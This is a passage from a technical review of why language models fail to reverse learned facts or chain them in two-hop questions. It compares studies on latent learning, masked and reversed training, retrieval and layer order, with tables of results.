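The four papers address related questions in different ways. Balesni and colleagues propose a mismatch between the two representations but don't measure it. Wang and Sun infer one from the designs that restore reversal. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* compares a phrase that implies an entity with the entity's name, at the same layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses cosine similarity to compare the same entity across two layers.

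*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also tests whether a model represents an entity consistently when that entity is the answer to different facts. The experiment replaced the bridge entity's state with the state for the same entity as the answer to another fact. As training went on, the model increasingly gave the right final answer despite the swap, and two-hop accuracy rose at the same time. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which the states for a bridge entity are scattered at first and draw together as multi-hop reasoning emerges. Because both states in the swap experiment represent the entity as an answer, the result shows that these representations become consistent with one another, but not whether they match the model's representation of the entity as a subject.

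The two main studies of two-hop questions also attribute failures to different lookups. Shi concludes that the second lookup is intact but receives the wrong input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* concludes that the input is sound but the second lookup is missing. The difference in their second facts can explain the disagreement. Shi's came from pretraining, where the models had probably practiced using them as a second step. In the other study, the failures involved second facts without such practice. When both facts are invented, both faults are likely to be present, which would explain why models fail completely and why correcting one fault at a time hasn't fixed the problem. A direct test would apply Shi's loss to "Russ's spouse is Hay" while also training the upper layers to look up Hay's birthplace.

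Karmim and colleagues found that pretraining on text that named the bridge entity made the entity easier to detect in models' hidden states but did not improve their two-hop accuracy. This is another reason to doubt that a clearer representation of the bridge entity is enough. The entity may be represented in a form that the second lookup can't use, or there may be no lookup available to use it.

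The case is weaker for reversal. None of these studies measured the two forms of an entity in a pretrained model that had failed to reverse a fact, so the internal evidence that would link the curses is still missing. Shi's loss would probably not help with reversal either, because it moves the state for "Russ's spouse" towards a fixed representation of "Hay", which gives the model no way to get from Hay back to Russ. Reversal also doesn't seem to require a unified representation, since Coda-Forno and colleagues find that models cured of the curse appear to store the two directions separately.

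### Reasoning without a bridge entity

Role inconsistency predicts that out-of-context reasoning is easier when no entity has to change from an answer into a subject. The successes with age comparisons and with "City 50337" fit this prediction, because those questions name every entity the model has to look up. The prediction also applies to some failures that don't look like two-hop questions. For example, to determine whether a birth month was even-numbered, Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to retrieve the month as an answer and then use it as an input.

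The account does much less to explain why models often failed to act on a description even when they could recall it. A request to answer as Pangolin names Pangolin, so no entity has to change roles. Perhaps fine-tuning stores "German" as a word to output, when the model needs it to control which language it writes in. Shi's general principle, that training must store a fact in the form that later computation uses, is broad enough to cover this.

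But researchers can test this principle only if they can identify the required form in advance. For two-hop questions, they can use the model's state when it reads "Latvia" as the target. For Pangolin, the target might be the model's state when a prompt tells it to answer in German. If training the model's representation of "Pangolin" towards that state made the model follow the description, role inconsistency would look like one case of a wider problem with how fine-tuning stores facts.

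## Does training encode only what the training task needed?

In training, a model learns the facts it has to predict, but often only in the form in which it has to predict them. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers this as a common explanation of the reversal curse, failures of multi-hop reasoning, and failures outside language, such as when an agent can't find its way to an object it has often passed. This account covers more cases than any other proposed explanation, but it is more a description of the failures than an explanation of them.

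### Rats in a maze

The idea comes from experiments on rats. In 1929 the psychologist H. C. Blodgett gave one group of rats food at the end of every run through a maze, and gave two other groups none for the first few days. Knowt's *Tolman (1948)*, a set of study notes, reports that the rats without food seemed to learn little, but their errors dropped sharply once they found food. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning*, a textbook lesson, describes a similar experiment by Edward Tolman, in which one group found no food until day 11. By day 12 these rats were as accurate as rats that had found food from the start.

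Tolman used the term "latent learning" to describe how rats learned a maze before they had any use for the knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues define it as learning information that the present task doesn't need but a later task might. They argue that neural networks mostly fail to do this. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering particular events, impairs latent learning in some animal experiments but not in others. Because of these findings, they asked whether a memory of individual training examples would help models too.

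### The claim in symbols

Let x be an input, such as a document, and t a task cue, such as a question about it. The right answer is f(x, t), and the model trains on sequences of the form

[x, t, f(x, t)].

Someone could also ask another question, t′, about the same document. Suppose the model has learned from other documents to answer questions of this kind, and would answer t′ correctly with x in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on the sequence above will still not, in general, teach the model f(x, t′) in a way it can use when x is absent. They expect this even if the model could predict that t′ was a likely question.

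In their example, x is "Plato taught Aristotle", t is "Who did Plato teach?" and t′ is "Who taught Aristotle?". After training on x and t, the model should do as follows:

| | "Who did Plato teach?" | "Who taught Aristotle?" |
|---|---|---|
| With the sentence in the prompt | Right | Right |
| Without it | Right | Wrong |

The lower left cell shows that the model has learned the fact, and the upper right cell shows that it can reverse the relation. The last question requires only these two things, but the model can't combine them.

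The claim doesn't always hold, because models also learn associations among inputs, questions and answers, and these may be enough to answer an untrained question. In a trivial case, if every question about a document has the same answer, the model doesn't need to train on all of them. The claim therefore applies only when t′ is "sufficiently different" from what the model trained on, and the sketch doesn't include a measure of that difference.

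Two-hop questions also fit the sketch less neatly than reversal does. Neither "Russ's spouse is Hay" nor "Hay was born in Showing" is enough on its own to work out where Russ's spouse was born. For the two-hop answer to be latent in x, x has to stand for two documents that never appeared together in training.

### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested the contrast between the table's rows on a pretrained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, with only an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to wrong ones, without showing it the options.

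Besides the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, they used three datasets of their own:

- A hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test asks whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- Sixty-nine syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test asks how yomp and troff are related, with six possible answers.
- A "semantic structure" of 110 categories of animals and objects, described in 2,200 short articles. The hierarchy is realistic but the words are nonsense, so dogs might be "gruds" and mammals "abmes".

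They also tried to fix the problem by having a language model write out what followed from the training text and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. They used one prompt to get rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence, and another, which included the whole dataset, to get the consequences of one document.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Dataset in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
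|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Almost perfect | Similarly high |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Lowest | Somewhat better | Best |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Best |
| Semantic structure, reversed | Above chance | Better | Better |

The first row overstates the failure in one respect. The test offered four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always chose names it had been trained to give as answers, whatever the description. This bias could hide a weak link between the description and the right name.

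The syllogism result is consistent with the two-hop curse because both premises appeared in the same training example. The team also suggests that the model could get some syllogisms right by association, without following the logic.

The last row is a more interesting exception, because fine-tuning alone produced some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model trained on both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can also connect eagles to birds through wings. "Russ's spouse is Hay" has no related facts to provide a second connection. But putting the dataset in the prompt hardly helped in a harder test on the same structure, where the model had only one fact about a category, its parent, and had to infer everything that followed.

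Putting facts in the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning on them. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests, including the syllogisms, with the dataset in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also considerably lowered the larger model's score when the dataset was in its prompt. The contrast in the Plato table thus depends on a model that can reason well about text in its prompt.

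### What self-generated data can show

Adding inferences to the training data is a practical remedy because nobody has to write the missing facts by hand. It is weaker as evidence about the cause, because the added text can state the reverse fact outright. Its success shows that the original data contained enough information to answer the question, and that extra computation before training can make that information usable.

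The model learned more from the augmented data when each document was split into single sentences. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that when a document states a fact twice in different words, the first statement makes the second easy to predict. The prediction error on the second is then small, which corresponds to y − ȳ being close to zero in Zhu and colleagues' update rule. Gradient descent therefore changes the weights little, and the model learns little from the second statement even if it is useful.

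### Facts that a model can recite but not use

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained models from scratch on four kinds of task. The clearest uses 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into output symbols. For each codebook, the training data contain its definition, 64 messages encoded with it, and 64 documents that give both the definition and an encoded message. For some codebooks, the team left certain symbols out of every message, so these symbols appeared only in the definitions.

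The trained model could recite a codebook's whole definition when given the codebook's name. It could also encode messages made of symbols that never appeared in the training messages if the definition was in its prompt, but otherwise it got almost none of those messages right. The weights stored the pairs for these symbols, but during training the model had needed them only to recite the definition.

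The reversal test used 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The model trained on all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of the reverse ones, and an eighth of the training examples showed both directions together. The model could reverse a fact given in its prompt, but its accuracy on the 200 reversals left out of training was close to zero.

The team enlarged the semantic structure to 1,100 categories and gave the model 64 options per question. At first the model reversed facts fairly well. The team then took the wrong options from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, so the model could no longer succeed by knowing, for example, that birds tend to have wings. Its accuracy fell, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from such associations.

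The navigation test is the closest to Tolman's. An agent moved through mazes that each held 20 objects, and it saw only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it. During training, it had to reach 15 of the objects in each maze, and it often passed the other five on the way. One version used reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes, while the other trained the agent to imitate the best routes in 100 mazes. In both, the agent was much worse at reaching the five objects that had never been its goal, although it sometimes found them by exploring.

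Training also required the agents to reconstruct or predict what they saw, so they had not simply ignored these objects. Language models are likewise trained to predict every word of a document. The failure is in how a model can use what it has stored, so "training encodes only what the task needed" is accurate only if "needed" includes the form of the knowledge as well as its content.

### Giving the model its old documents back

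Lampinen and colleagues then gave the models a perfect search engine, which they call oracle retrieval. It added to the prompt a training document that contained the necessary information, usually along with unrelated ones, for a total of three to seven documents. The models had this help in both training and testing, and they were not trained to predict the retrieved text.

With retrieval, the models did very well on the missing codebook symbols and the missing reversals. They improved less on the semantic structure. In the mazes they improved significantly but remained far from perfect. Unrelated documents alone did not help with reversal, and neither did larger training batches, so the benefit came from the content of the retrieved text.

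Models also must learn to use a retrieved document. When the team removed the training examples that put a fact and its reverse side by side, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%, even with retrieval. Accuracy on the codebooks was about 6% without the corresponding examples. Practice at combining information within one document seems to teach a model to combine a question with text from a retrieved document.

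A real system would have to find the right document itself, a problem Lampinen and colleagues deliberately left aside. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026 adds a test in which performance fell as the number of retrieved documents grew. Search should be easier for reversal than for two-hop questions. A search for "Hay" will find "Russ's spouse is Hay" as readily as a search for "Russ", because text search matches a name wherever it appears in a sentence. But "Where was Russ's spouse born?" doesn't contain the name "Hay", so a simple search may find the document about the marriage and miss the one about the birthplace. The system would have to read the first document and then search again for "Hay".

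Improvement from retrieval tells us little about why a model fails without it, because retrieval lets the model answer from facts in the prompt instead of recalling them from its weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* treats answering from the prompt as a different problem from reversing stored knowledge. Retrieval could help whether the fact was missing from the weights, stored in only one direction, or merely hard to recall.

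### Reasoning separates the failures

The two failures look alike in the formal sketch, but they differ in what the question gives the model to start recall from. In the codebook case, the question names the codebook, so a model that can recite the definition could write it out and then encode the message. In the Plato case, the question names "Aristotle", so the model would first have to get from that name to the sentence that begins with "Plato" before it could write the sentence out.

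Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen found a similar division in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026). They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two invented semantic structures, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length about one of them. For comparison, they trained another version on added inferences about the same structure.

The comparison model did no better than one trained only on the original facts when tested on the structure without added inferences. The reasoning model performed about the same on both structures. It was strongest where it could chain several facts together, and it came close to a model with the whole dataset in its prompt on syllogisms about the first structure. It remained far behind that model on reversals with no such chain.

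The model managed some reversals with the invented celebrities by recalling names one at a time and checking whether each person's description matched the question. Asked who was the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled Cassidy Hammond, an architect, then Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and so on. Each step went from a name to a description, the direction it had learned. The team had also trained the model to produce random names from the dataset, because it could only check names it had produced. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. Reasoning did better, but its success rate on a single attempt was low, partly because the model often made mistakes when checking names.

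### A mechanism or a description?

The idea of latent learning led to new tests, so it is more than a new name for known failures. If the problem is that training ties knowledge to a goal, we can expect models to have trouble with the mazes without needing a theory of facts and names. The account also fits a result from Coda-Forno and colleagues. Their models could reverse facts after training with masked words, but scored 0% if that training never made them predict the name that the reverse question asks for.

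This explanation is incomplete, however. Lampinen and colleagues point out that nothing in training directly pushes the weights to encode an answer the model never has to give, but that is also true whenever a model generalises successfully. Training never rewarded Huang and colleagues' models for predicting that Raul speaks French, and they predicted it anyway. The lack of a reward explains why success isn't guaranteed, but not why models can give some untrained answers and not others.

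Ma and colleagues identify the block of a weight matrix that would have to hold the reverse facts, and prove that training on the forward facts leaves it at zero. Their theory suggests which examples might fill it, including sentences like "The name of Bob is Bob". The idea of latent learning gives no reason to expect such a sentence to help, because it adds no information about anyone's marriage.

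The codebook result also doesn't show whether the missing ability is storage or recall. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on the context, and the result fits that description just as well.

Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that reasoning could not repair some reversal failures because transformers trained on next-token prediction acquire a rigid memory of keys and values. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis, which is close to the one-way lookup that other researchers have proposed. If it is right, one-way storage explains one type of the broader failure that the term "latent learning" describes.

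### How the account treats success

The Pangolin result looks like a counterexample, since some models replied in German when the prompt named only Pangolin's maker. Lampinen and colleagues reply that associations may be enough to reveal the answer, even if several are needed, and that success rates in such studies are usually low. They stress that models do badly at the one kind of generalisation they describe but generalise well in many other ways. They leave the exact boundary to future work and suggest that varied training data may affect it.

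The reply about association is hard to apply consistently. If a model can go from the maker to Pangolin and from Pangolin to German by association, it should also be able to go from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing. The first chain may be easier because, for instance, pretraining had made German familiar and hundreds of paraphrases described each chatbot. But those explanations concern representations and data, and calling the process association adds nothing to them.

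The sketch doesn't cover the hidden cities of Treutlein and colleagues. One distance from "City 50337" to a known city doesn't identify it as Paris, so retrieving that single document wouldn't answer the question, but models trained on thousands of distances often answered it correctly. This doesn't refute Lampinen and colleagues, who accept that learning in the weights is good at combining many experiences, but it shows that a model can learn something it didn't have to produce in any training example.

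### What would refute it

If researchers call a success associative only after seeing it, no result can count against the associative account. They would need to measure the associations first, for example by checking whether a simple model of which words occur together can pick the right answer. A clear counterexample would then be a question that a transformer can answer from its weights but the simple model can't, where training included that kind of question only about other facts.

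In Wang and Sun's reversal experiment, models reversed many facts that they had learned in only one direction, which is latent learning by the definition in the sketch. *Latent learning* reports a reversal test with much the same design, but its model scored close to zero. Wang and Sun used more entities, but nobody has established whether that explains the difference.

Lampinen and colleagues limit their claim to gradient-based learning "in present architectures", which leaves room for such exceptions. But both experiments used transformers and gradient descent, and both left the same kind of question out of the training data. Whether the training task needed the answer therefore can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

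## Do the three failures respond to the same remedies?

On the evidence so far, the three failures mostly do not respond to the same remedies. Training a model to predict words in any order largely cures the reversal curse on invented facts, but having it write out the steps does little. Writing out the steps works well on two-hop questions, and so does a second pass through the same layers in small models. But few studies have tried the same remedy on both failures, so most of these differences come from comparing separate experiments, not from tests on a single model.

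### The order in which a model predicts words

Probability theory gives two ways to work out how likely two words are to appear together:

p(Russ, Hay) = p(Russ) · p(Hay | Russ) = p(Hay) · p(Russ | Hay)

A next-token model that trains on "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns only to predict each token from the ones before it. Nothing in training makes its estimates agree with those for the reverse order. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) treats the reversal curse as one case of this mismatch. The tokens in a text of length D can be predicted in D factorial (D!) orders. A model has the factorization curse if the product of its conditional probabilities changes when the tokens are predicted in a different order from the one it trained on. The same problem arises when a model has read footballers' names followed by their statistics and is asked which player fits a given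 set of statistics.

On this account, the fault lies in the training objective, meaning what the model has to predict and from what. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this by changing the objective and keeping the model and the facts the same. They used GLM, a type of model that can train either on next-token prediction or on filling in blanks with the words on both sides visible. They also adapted Llama to do something similar during fine-tuning. After training on name-first facts about the invented celebrities, the models named the right person from a description this often:

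| Model | Next-token prediction | Filling in blanks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | 0% | 88% |
| GLM 10B | 0% | 74% |
| Llama 7B | 0% | 68% |
| Llama 13B | 0% | 72% |

Unlike GLM, Llama had not been trained to fill in blanks during pretraining, so its improvement shows that changing the objective in fine-tuning is enough to help. However, the adapted Llama models still rarely produced the right answer when the facts put the description first and the question asked for the description, although they gave that answer a higher probability.

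### Training on reversed text

Another approach keeps next-token prediction but changes the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. The model learns the reversed text as if it were a second language.

The size of the parts matters because reversing a text word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model learns to produce the name in the wrong order. The team measured this effect with invented names of different lengths. The table gives accuracy on reverse questions held out of training.

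| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward text only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus text reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Plus reversed text with names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting the text into random chunks also works if the chunks can be as long as the answer. With chunks of up to 25 tokens, Llama 2 7B's score on questions about the invented celebrities rose from 0% to 99% when the answer was a name, and from 4% to 70% when it was a description. Keeping only names whole gave 90% for names and 6% for descriptions, because the descriptions were still scrambled.

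This is weaker evidence about the cause than Lv and colleagues' result, because the reversed text puts "Hay" before "Russ" and so comes close to supplying the missing fact. The model still has to carry that fact over into ordinary grammar, though. The method has some practical promise. Golovneva and colleagues also used it to pretrain a model with 1.4 billion parameters. When given the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, the model answered correctly within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation on forward text only.

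### Hiding words at random

Masked training hides some of a text's words and makes the model predict them from the rest. It seems the obvious remedy for a problem of order, but the standard version, which always hides the same share of the words, did badly in Kitouni and colleagues' tests. They taught models pairs of invented keys and values, with several tokens in each, and tested questions that training had left out:

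| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction, plus text reversed token by token | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Masking at a random rate | 100% | 100% |

A fixed masking rate seldom hides the whole of a long name, so the model learns to complete names from their visible parts. The model also gets little practice with the nearly empty texts it has to fill in when writing an answer. The successful version picks a new rate between 0 and 1 for each example.

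The two remedies gave different results on one of the hardest reverse questions, which gives only a person's birth date and asks for their full name. Reverse training stayed near 0%, while random-rate masking reached 68%. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that because the name comes after all the other details in a reversed biography, the model links it to all of them jointly. Random masking sometimes hides most of those details, which would give the model practice at recalling the name from a birth date alone. The results are only loosely comparable, because the masking test used 10,000 people and the reverse training test used 100,000.

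Kitouni and colleagues also checked whether models had merely learned to swap names. They used statements of the form A→B→C and asked which item comes before B and which comes after. A model trained on reversed text with no marker for the reversal gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time. Adding a marker or using random-rate masking removed these errors.

The gain on real text was much smaller. On facts from Wikipedia passages, a small model trained with random-rate masking answered 7.9% of reverse questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for a next-token model of the same size, and it did slightly worse on forward questions (11% against 14%). Learning with masking is also slow. On the birth-date question, reverse accuracy was still rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. Changing the objective therefore works well on short synthetic facts, but nobody has shown that it would be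 worthwhile in a large commercial model.

### Order or meaning?

The success of these remedies suggests that models fail at reversal because of order, not because they misunderstand inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* separates these explanations with questions that require the inverse relation but keep the original order. The study trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on statements such as "A is the father of B", leaving out "B is the son of A" for the test families.

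The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but it keeps the order of the training sentence by naming A and asking for B. The models' best accuracy on such questions was above 95%, but accuracy was far lower when the question named B and asked for A. The gap was about the same for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to misunderstand.

The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. A masked diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words, also showed almost no gap. The comparison with the diffusion model is only qualitative, because the team hadn't yet worked out how to train it fully.

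I am not fully convinced by the study's conclusion that the models understood inverses. With 2,000 training samples, they scored above 95%, but the same models failed almost completely when the prompt gave the fact about new people. They may have answered with the name that followed A in training. But the result for "friend" doesn't depend on whether the models understood inverses, and is enough to show that order matters by itself.

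The study also separates reversal from other out-of-context reasoning. No training sentence states the answer to "Who is the son of A?", but the models gave it from their weights. They mostly couldn't use the same stored sentence to get from B to A.

### Two directions, two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact that it can read either way, or it might store two. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for the difference. They compared masked training with a method for GPT-style models that puts a copy of the text with words hidden in front of the full text. In both cases they then repeated the training without ever hiding the first entity, such as "Russ" in "Russ's spouse is Hay". These are the scores on reverse questions:

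| Facts | Masked training | Masked copy before the text | Either method, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

So the model has to predict "Russ" at some point in training, and seeing the words on both sides isn't enough. In the forward direction too, a model that was always given "Hay" and never had to predict it scored 0% at completing the original sentence. The successful models didn't answer "Russ" when the question used the relation the wrong way round, so they had learned more than a loose association between the names.

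The team then compared the states inside the MLPs at the point where the model predicts the missing entity, using cosine distance:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

On average over 20 facts, the state for a fact stayed far from the state for its reverse. The researchers then subtracted one state from the other and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between two separate facts. If the models had one general way to reverse a fact, the classifier should have detected it. It couldn't distinguish reversed pairs from unrelated facts with the masked-copy method, and with masked training it mostly confused them with other facts about the same entity.

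The distances alone are weak evidence for two separate entries. One state leads to the answer "Hay" and the other to "Russ", so they would probably differ even if both drew on the same entry. The classifier is a better test, but it can detect only linear patterns, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. The need for training on predicting "Russ" is the strongest of the three results, because it shows that learning the forward direction doesn't produce the reverse one.

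*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* may seem to disagree, since it argues that forward and reverse questions share stored information. It starts from a gap in the usual explanation. Hiding "Russ" in "Russ is Hay" (the relation is omitted here) teaches a model to fill a blank before "Hay", but the reverse question puts the blank after "Hay", and it isn't obvious why learning to do the first would help with the second.

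In a one-layer model, the word "Hay" at position j adds this amount to the score for "Russ" at a blank in position i:

αᵢⱼ · Y(Russ, Hay)

Here α is how strongly the blank attends to "Hay", and Y is how strongly "Hay" supports "Russ". Many current models encode position in a way that affects α but not Y. Training with the blank before "Hay" therefore raises the same Y that the model uses when the blank comes after "Hay", provided the blank still attends to "Hay".

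The study tested this by changing how one-layer models encode position. The models were trained on sequences of 10 or 20 tokens, with pairs of letters in one order only.

| How the model encodes position | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Added to each word's vector, so it affects Y | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE, which rotates the vectors that set α | 43.1% | 55.7% |
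| ALiBi, which adds a fixed amount for distance to the attention score | 99.8% | 99.5% |

A next-token model of similar size scored 0%. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, fine-tuning on parent-child facts stated in one order steadily raised the probability of the correct answer in the reverse direction, although it stayed below the probability of the correct answer in the forward direction.

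The two studies are compatible because they mean different things by "forward". In the diffusion analysis, the model predicts "Russ" from "Hay" in both questions, and only the position of the blank changes. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare predicting "Hay" from "Russ" with predicting "Russ" from "Hay". In the one-layer model, these two predictions use separate numbers, Y(Hay, Russ) and Y(Russ, Hay). Masked training raises both because it sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' theory that each prediction strengthens only its own link, and masking works by adding predictions.

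### Would the same changes help with two-hop questions?

There is little reason to expect the three failures to respond to the same remedies. Masking and reversed text change which words in a document the model predicts from which others. "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" are separate documents, so hiding or reordering the words in each never makes the model predict "Showing" from "Russ". In the one-layer model, no example raises Y(Showing, Russ).

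Masking might indirectly help two-hop recall. It trains the model to use "Hay" as a clue and to predict it as an answer in each sentence, which might bring the two representations of Hay closer together. This is a guess, because these studies tested reversal and not two-hop recall.

Kitouni and colleagues report that random-rate masking improves planning. They gave models a graph with several paths from a starting point and asked for the path to a given end. Models trained on next-token prediction were 50% accurate, the same as choosing the first step at random, while models trained with random-rate masking were 100% accurate. But the whole graph was in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that masking helps models combine facts from their weights.

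### The order of the layers

For two-hop questions, the order that matters is the order of steps inside the model. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions about real facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, using the same two checks that Balesni and colleagues later used.

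To see what a hidden state contains, the researchers inserted it into another prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the state represents. The state at "Imagine" yielded the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The bridge entity usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

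If a model identifies "John Lennon" too late, its computation may already be past the layers that hold his wife's name. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at 11.9 when it failed. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

A more direct test, called back-patching, gives the model a second chance to use its early layers. The researchers took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. They tried this on questions that a model had got wrong although it knew both facts:

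| Model | Wrong answers corrected, patching at the end of the first hop | Wrong answers corrected, patching at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |

These figures are upper limits because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs, so some successes may be luck, and nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Still, back-patching adds no information and changes no weights, so many of these failures probably happen because the model retrieves a fact too late, not because it hasn't stored it.

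Layer order can't explain every two-hop failure. Balesni and colleagues trained two sets of invented facts into layers in the right order, and the model still failed to combine them. This explanation fits best when the second fact is natural and the model can already look it up, as in Shi's experiments on the bridge entity.

Reversal has no such constraint. "Whose spouse is Hay?" needs only one lookup, and "Hay" is available from the first layer, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that extra layers didn't help. If this is right, back-patching should not help with reversal, but Biran and colleagues tested it only on two-hop questions.

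### Remedies compared

The table lists these results with those for the other remedies. The last column covers tests in which a model has to use a fact in some other way, such as imitating Pangolin or encoding a message with a codebook. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far tested that combination.

| Condition | Reversal | Two-hop questions | Using a fact in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
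| Facts in the prompt | Works | Works | Works for codebooks |
| Chain of thought | Little help with isolated facts | Works | Works for birth months |
| Paraphrases in one order | No help | Not enough for two invented facts | Helps models imitate chatbots |
| Shared document | Fails even though both names share a sentence | Works in some models, perhaps through a direct link | – |
| One natural fact | – | About 20% | Near-perfect for inferring a language from a city |
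| Prediction in any order | Works on synthetic facts | – | – |
| More layers, or a second pass through them | More layers don't help | A second pass works in small models | – |
| Identity bridge | About half of couples in Llama | Works in small models with few relations | – |
| Perfect retrieval | Works | – | Works for codebooks |

The remedies in the first and last rows provide the least evidence about whether the failures share a cause, because both put the fact in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it.

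Of the remedies researchers have tested on both the reversal curse and the two-hop curse, chain of thought differs most clearly in its effect, because only the two-hop question can be broken into forward steps. Putting the related facts in the same document also affects the two curses differently.

The main evidence for a shared remedy is the identity bridge, which has helped with both the reversal curse and the two-hop curse, though in different models and with differently worded examples.

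### Can models learn one skill but not the other?

Small models in which each entity is a single token seem to show a sharper contrast. Wang and Sun's models extended reversal to facts they had seen in only one direction, but Wang and colleagues' grokked model never learned to use a fact as the second hop if it had seen that fact only by itself.

Both experiments trained transformers from scratch and tested a skill on facts that did not appear in the training examples of that skill. But Wang and Sun used a different loss and more lenient scoring, and their training data included more entities.

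A third experiment, the reversal test from *Latent learning*, which Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated, also uses one token per entity and gives almost every fact in both directions. Next-token models still scored close to 0% on the missing reversals, so one token per entity and many two-way examples are not enough for reversal to generalise. Until someone explains why Wang and Sun's models succeeded and the models in this test failed, the contrast with composition is only suggestive.

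To compare the remedies fairly, researchers could train one model on one set of facts, include both reverse statements and two-hop questions for most of them, and test reversal and two-hop reasoning on the rest. Training one copy of the model with random-rate masking and another with a second pass through the layers would show whether each remedy helps with one failure or both.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* also trained models on the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, then tested them on new people described in the prompt. The models got almost nothing right after 50,000 training samples and reached 47.6% accuracy after 100,000. For inverse and symmetric relations, 10,000 samples were enough to reach about 95%. Composition was therefore harder to learn even when the facts were in the prompt, but this doesn't show how well the models would compose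 facts stored in their weights.

In the other result, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a single Gemini model in reasoning, which helped it much more with syllogisms than with isolated reversals. The syllogisms don't quite test the two-hop curse, because their premises appeared in the same training example, but the same remedy had clearly different effects on the two tasks.
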